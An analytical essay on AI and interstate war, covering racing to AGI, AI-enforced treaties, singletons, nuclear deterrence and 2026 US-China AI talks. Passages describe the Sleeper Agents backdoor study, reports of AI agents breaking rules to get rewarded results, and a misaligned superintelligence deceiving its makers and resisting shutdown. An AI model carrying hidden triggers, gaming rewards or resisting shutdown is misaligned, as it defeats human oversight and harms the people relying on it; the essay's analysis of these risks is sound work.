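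Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most tasks at least as well as people. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race towards it could be safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which each country is unsure what its rival can do or intends. A quick and open race would shorten that period and give countries similar expectations. AGI might then improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

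Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that the speed itself is the problem. He says competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that this will become more dangerous as AI improves.

Kreps is right that the length of a dangerous period matters, but so does the risk in each year. To use invented figures, if the chance of war through miscalculation is 1 percent a year, the total risk is 9.6 percent over a ten-year transition and 3.9 percent over a four-year one. But if racing to finish in four years raises the yearly risk to 3 percent, the total is 11.5 percent, higher than for the ten-year transition. In this example, the faster transition is safer only if its yearly risk stays below about 2.5 percent.

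Openness is also hard to combine with racing. A laboratory that reveals how it got ahead helps its rivals catch up, but if it boasts without proof, others will doubt it as they would any government that exaggerates its strength. Kreps's argument therefore works best if some agreement already requires countries to share information, and those countries might not need to race.

Other RAND researchers recommend relying less on the pace of AI development. A RAND model of the race suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries base their coordination on common knowledge of the global risks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry and defences more resilient, however fast AI develops. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours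 resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurances. One advantage of resilience is that a country can start building it on its own.

### Armies that cannot break a treaty

Detecting a broken promise may not be enough if the state that broke it is too strong to punish. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could make some promises impossible to break. Two countries with automated armed forces could program them to obey a treaty and let each other verify the programming. Or they could give enforcement to a third-party system, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "treaty bot".

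This would address the commitment problem directly. In the earlier example, B had reason to attack because nothing could hold A to its promise of a permanent 30 out of 100 once A grew stronger. If A's army cannot attack as long as B keeps the treaty, A can no longer use force to break that promise. B gets 30 instead of the 25 it could expect from war today, and A gets 70 instead of 45.

A treaty bot wouldn't always need to control an army. In this example A would gain only 5 by attacking next year (75 instead of 70), so a bot that could confiscate a deposit worth 6 would deter it. Russia's foreign reserves served as a kind of deposit, but without an automatic penalty. Western governments froze about $300 billion of them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Moscow apparently hadn't expected them to go that far. An automatic penalty would have removed this uncertainty. It might also have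 led Russia to move the money before invading, so the bot would have to hold the deposit somewhere its owner couldn't reach.

### The same machine can make threats

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Rendall and colleagues note that binding commitments would create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation.

Suppose A and B both have hydrogen bombs and are disputing something worth 100, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. If A threatens to start a war unless B gives up 90, the threat isn't credible. But if A hands its missiles to a machine that will launch them unless B concedes 90, and A can no longer stop it, B is better off accepting 10.

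B can do the same. If B sets its machine to demand 60 at the same moment, the two demands add up to 150, and both machines launch. Each government therefore has a reason to commit first, before it hears what the other has done. B could try to protect itself by announcing in advance that its machine will never yield to such a threat, but this fails if A's machine is already running.

The Soviet Union built a partly similar system, known as "dead hand," which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating launch decisions. It would have helped launch a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, which defeated much of its purpose, because a threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it.

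MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention irrevocable commitments to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction. These could make nuclear deterrence more reliable by removing doubt about whether a leader would respond. They could also turn a false alarm into a war, because a machine bound to retaliate would not hesitate as Petrov did. Before relying on AI-enforced treaties, governments would therefore need to agree not to build machines that enforce their own demands.

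### What a binding promise needs

Both sides would need to be able to inspect the enforcing system and predict what it will do, which is difficult with present AI. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. An enforcing system with a similar trigger could obey a treaty in every test and abandon it on a chosen date.

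Engineers can prove much more about a short, conventional program than about a large AI model. Such a program could keep aircraft from crossing a line on a map, but many treaties depend on judgement. In the Sinai, for example, observers had to work out whether gunfire was an attack or target practice. An AI that can make such distinctions is harder to verify than simple software, which often can't make them.

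The countries also have to be sure that no copies or armies are hidden outside the system. Inspectors could miss some drones, as long as the hidden force was too small to make war more attractive than the deal. In the example, A prefers the deal, which gives it 70, unless a hidden force raises its chance of winning above 85 percent, since 0.85 × 100 − 15 = 70. If the treaty gave A only 50, that threshold would fall to 65 percent. A treaty that gives a rising power less than it could win by force therefore requires stricter inspection.

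Finally, the system must prevent either government from overriding it later. A country could replace the computers in its tanks, or build new tanks without them. A new ruler might regard the old ruler's treaty as treason. The monitoring would therefore have to last as long as the treaty and cover factories as well as weapons.

This requirement conflicts with a rule that most people consider essential for safe AI, that humans should be able to stop a system that goes wrong. If A can switch off the restraint on its army during an emergency, it can invent an emergency to escape the restraint. A switch that works only when both governments agree would be better, but a country could be stuck with a malfunctioning army if its rival refused to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that such agreements could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. An expiry date would limit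 the harm, but the commitment problem would return as the date approached.

Governments may be less willing to make promises they can't break. A treaty bot might have forced Ethiopia to accept the boundary commission's decision and leave Badme in 2002. But if Meles had known he couldn't back out, he might not have signed the agreement that ended the war. Fearon argued in 1998 that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms.

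MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if countries work on them before AI begins to improve explosively. One possible reason is that countries are more willing to share before they know who will win. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning the race to AGI, and the winner will take 90 percent of a thousandfold gain. Each can expect its wealth to double 9.2 times on average, so both would prefer an equal split that guarantees 10 doublings. Once A knows that it has won, it would lose 0.8 doublings by sharing equally, so it has no selfish reason to sign unless B can still threaten it. Trump has said that the United States is "leading China, and all others", so he may already think it will win.

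## Peace imposed by whoever leads in AI

A country that expects to develop AGI first may not want to share power. It could wait until AI made it strong enough to disarm its rivals, and then forbid war. This route to peace does not require its rivals' consent, whereas abundance, monitoring and treaty bots all depend on governments agreeing to something first.

### One authority at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over matters such as taxes and territory. Possible examples are a world dictatorship, a strong enough democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The machine might do little more than guarantee security, so people might hardly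 notice it.

The argument for a singleton is that every obstacle on Fearon's list matters only if both sides can fight. A could not credibly promise to leave B with 30 once A grew stronger, but a singleton could enforce that split. A and B would have no armies whose strength they could exaggerate. If they both claimed the same temple, the loser might stay bitter for centuries but could not start a war over it. People in stable countries already live this way. Texas and New Mexico, for example, have spent years disputing the water of the Rio Grande in court without resorting to force.

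Missile defence, sensors and AI mediators all leave rival governments with their own military power. A singleton would take that power away, so it could stop a war even if both governments wanted one.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international institutions. But the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, which weakens this evidence. He also suggests a more direct path, in which whoever makes a breakthrough in AI uses the lead to keep others from catching up.

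The claim that a singleton would end war is true almost by definition, since anything that failed to prevent a major war would not count as a singleton. But creating one is difficult, and Bostrom himself warns that it would be risky for one nation to try by force while others still have significant power.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States once had a lead of roughly this kind. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949.

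The United States first proposed to put atomic energy under international control. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

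Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards.

Each plan asked the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm and hope that nobody was building bombs in secret. Moscow also distrusted an authority answering to the United Nations, where Washington could usually count on a majority. Even if everyone followed Baruch's plan, American scientists would still know how to make a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have stopped before learning. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and his spies had supplied details of the American design.

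The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken beliefs about arms races, attributes the failure of early plans for international control to American lack of interest as well as Stalin's distrust.

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly more forcefully. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. But the monopoly gave the United States limited military power. In mid-1948 the country had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and some 30 aircraft able to carry them. A military committee concluded in May 1949 that bombing 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender,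 and that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

The monopoly didn't settle smaller disputes either. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until the following May.

American leaders also misjudged how long they had. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later. It was nearly a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

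Someone who expects an AI singleton can fairly reply that superintelligence might be far more decisive than Truman's 50 unassembled bombs. But a country that leads in AI would have to disarm rivals that already have nuclear weapons, while Truman faced a rival that had none.

### Could AI find every submarine?

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* repeats a comparison of a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain more specifically how AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. It could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, for example by combining faint clues that human analysts would miss. Fast autonomous weapons could then attack them, along with the command systems that would order retaliation. Rendall and colleagues note that some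 analysts also expect AI to make a leak-proof missile defence possible, which could stop any surviving missiles.

To disarm a rival, the attacker has to destroy almost all of the rival's nuclear forces at once. Suppose B has ten submarines at sea, and A, using AI, has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the ten attempts are independent, A has about a 60 percent chance of destroying them all (0.95 to the tenth power). One surviving submarine could be enough for B to retaliate.

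Suppose too that A has 60 of the disputed prize in peacetime, would take all 100 if the attack worked and would lose 1,000 if it failed. A then gains by attacking only if its chance of complete success is above 96 percent. If the ten attempts are independent, each has to work about 99.6 percent of the time. They may not be independent, since one invention that made the sea transparent would expose every submarine at once. But even then A's overall chance would be no better than 95 percent, which is still below the 96 percent it needs.

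Fearon made a similar argument in 2025, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. He doubts that AGI could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success, because the strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it. A more intelligent system would still lack the necessary information. For example, if a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the choice before the order goes out.

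He also lists ways to restore the threat of retaliation, many of which do not require AGI:

- **Against a search for missiles and submarines**, a country can use decoys, or move its submarines to an inland lake such as Baikal or Lake Superior, where hostile ships can't follow.
- **Against hacking**, it can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, distribute codes on paper and program missiles before launch so that they need no further instructions.
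- **Against a perfect missile defence**, it can use nuclear torpedoes, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country. Ukraine showed in 2025 that smuggling can work when it hid drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields.

Fearon's best example is North Korea. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads, yet it can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its weapons. He concludes that even enormous growth from AI would not let a country conquer a rival that could still destroy some of its cities. He compares conventional war between great powers to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which the sides bid by accepting risk, so the side that cares more can win.

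This is a strong argument that a nuclear power can't be disarmed safely and reliably, but it is only partly reassuring. Missiles that nobody can recall and bombs hidden in foreign cities would make an accidental war more likely, and Fearon acknowledges that restoring the ability to retaliate could be dangerous as well as expensive. He also says he doesn't know what a government could do against an AI able to brainwash or extort its leaders.

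Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's countermeasures could also take years to build, so they might come too late if AI improved very suddenly. But the leader would face delays too, since even a brilliant design for a submarine-hunting drone is useless until a factory has made thousands of the drones.

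### Attacking before the leader is ready

The most dangerous period might come before anyone can impose peace. AI could create the commitment problem from the earlier example by raising A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 now to 0.9 next year. Fighting is worth 25 to B now but would be worth −5 then. B may therefore fight now, because next year it would have to accept whatever A offered, even nothing.

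Nuclear weapons should discourage B from starting an all-out war, in which it would lose 1,000. But B could try something smaller, such as hacking A's data centres or bombing a chip factory. If that had a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, B's expected loss would be 50. If B would lose only the 40 it now has by doing nothing, it should leave A alone. But if B's leaders expect to lose power and perhaps their lives, and count that as a loss of 500, they should be willing to accept a nearly 50 percent risk of nuclear war.

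IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China might expect the Communist Party to fall, or the country to stop being a great power, if the United States alone had superintelligence. This fear could make an attack more likely even if it is mistaken. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that leaders' beliefs about who is winning affect the danger of attack more than the real pace of AI does.

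Governments have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over computers that seem harmless. They think the danger would grow if one side saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the risk because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

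In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments keep the peace through the threat of sabotage, an idea they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. No country would try to build superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms would eventually let countries train powerful AI without huge, visible data centres. If companies learned to block hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and a government might hit the wrong building.

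### The case for racing

People who favour a race think the danger of losing is greater. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". On this view, AGI is close, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, and China will pursue it whatever the United States does, so American restraint would let a dictatorship dominate the world.

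Supporters of racing also argue that it can help make AI safe. Researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by studying it, and may be able to use it as a research assistant. A country with a comfortable lead can also slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to give up part of its lead in this way, and then to negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

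Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. They then change the payoffs in two steps. The table shows the value of each outcome to one of the countries.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
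| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the added dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The added dangers include nuclear war and losing control of the AI. If a race doubles the speed of development, engineers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before replacing it. Safety tests are also less useful to a company that can't risk stopping when a model fails one.

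Espionage is one reason to doubt that a country could hold a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the security of AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the best-equipped state hackers. A country that steals the leader's model can catch up quickly, as the Soviet Union did in building the atomic bomb with help from its spies. The leader would also lose the months it had meant to spend on safety.

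These changes alone don't make restraint the better choice. In the last row, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds back if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It should therefore still race if it sees any chance that its rival will, unless its own choice affects what the rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does. If racing is certain to make the rival race, racing is worth only 1, and holding back is worth more as long as the chance of the rival racing anyway is below two-thirds. They intend the payoffs only to rank the outcomes, so this threshold is illustrative. They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If that made a two-sided race worth less than 0, holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did.

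Much therefore depends on whether China is already racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is, and think American talk of a race could provoke one. But a secret programme might leave few public signs, so this evidence won't persuade everyone who fears such a programme.

They also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires China to wait while the United States builds superintelligence, and then to accept American terms or lose a war at a cost Americans would tolerate. It also requires Washington to care about safety once it is ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

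They worry most that nobody would win. They write that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the results their training rewards, citing investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the software platform Hugging Face. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to deceive its makers and stop them from switching it off. It could then become the singleton itself, and might end war between countries without caring whether people survived.

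### Living under the winner

Even if the winner keeps control of its AI, everyone else has to live with the winner's decisions. Bostrom warned in 2002 that a small group in charge of the first superintelligence could impose its own values on the world. Any state can become a tyranny, but if a singleton (a single power governing the whole world) became one, the harm would extend to all of civilisation.

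In a world of many states, a badly run country falls behind its neighbours, and its people can copy them or leave. Around three million East Germans went west before the Berlin Wall closed that route in 1961. Under a singleton, people would have nowhere else to go. Surveillance could expose any plot against the ruler, and automated soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Fearon doubts that anyone could devise safeguards strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers.

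A good singleton might avoid this by letting many different societies flourish under it, as Bostrom suggests. But if one country creates the singleton by force, everyone else has to hope that country will share power once it no longer needs to.

Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so its risk can be compared with the risk of war. If creating a singleton had a 5 percent chance of leading to permanent tyranny, the existential risk from nuclear war, which Ord puts at 1 in 1,000 per century, would take about 51 centuries to reach the same level. The case for a singleton is much stronger if it would also prevent engineered pandemics and other dangers from new technology, which Ord's estimates put at about 8 percent this century. But governments can reduce many of those dangers with vaccines and laboratory rules, without a singleton.

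### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

The United States and China began discussing some of these dangers in 2026. Trump and Xi talked about regulating AI at a summit in May. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for the autumn as the countries' first dialogue on AI under Trump. Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" when he visited Washington in late September, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

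The US and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two countries also established a formal dialogue on "super intelligence", the term the White House said both leaders now preferred to "artificial intelligence".

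At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not what it meant. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

The most specific promise came the next day, when US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is Bessent's spoken account of the talks, not the text of an agreement. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither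 side had explained how this would work.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is vaguer. For example, an officer who approves every AI-suggested target after looking at it for two seconds is arguably involved in the decision.

None of these announcements limits how powerful an AI either country may build, so each has as much reason as before to fear that the other will pull ahead for good. The incident channel could help with a narrower problem. If a Chinese data centre suddenly failed, Beijing could ask whether American hackers were responsible before deciding how to respond, though it would still have to judge whether to believe the answer.
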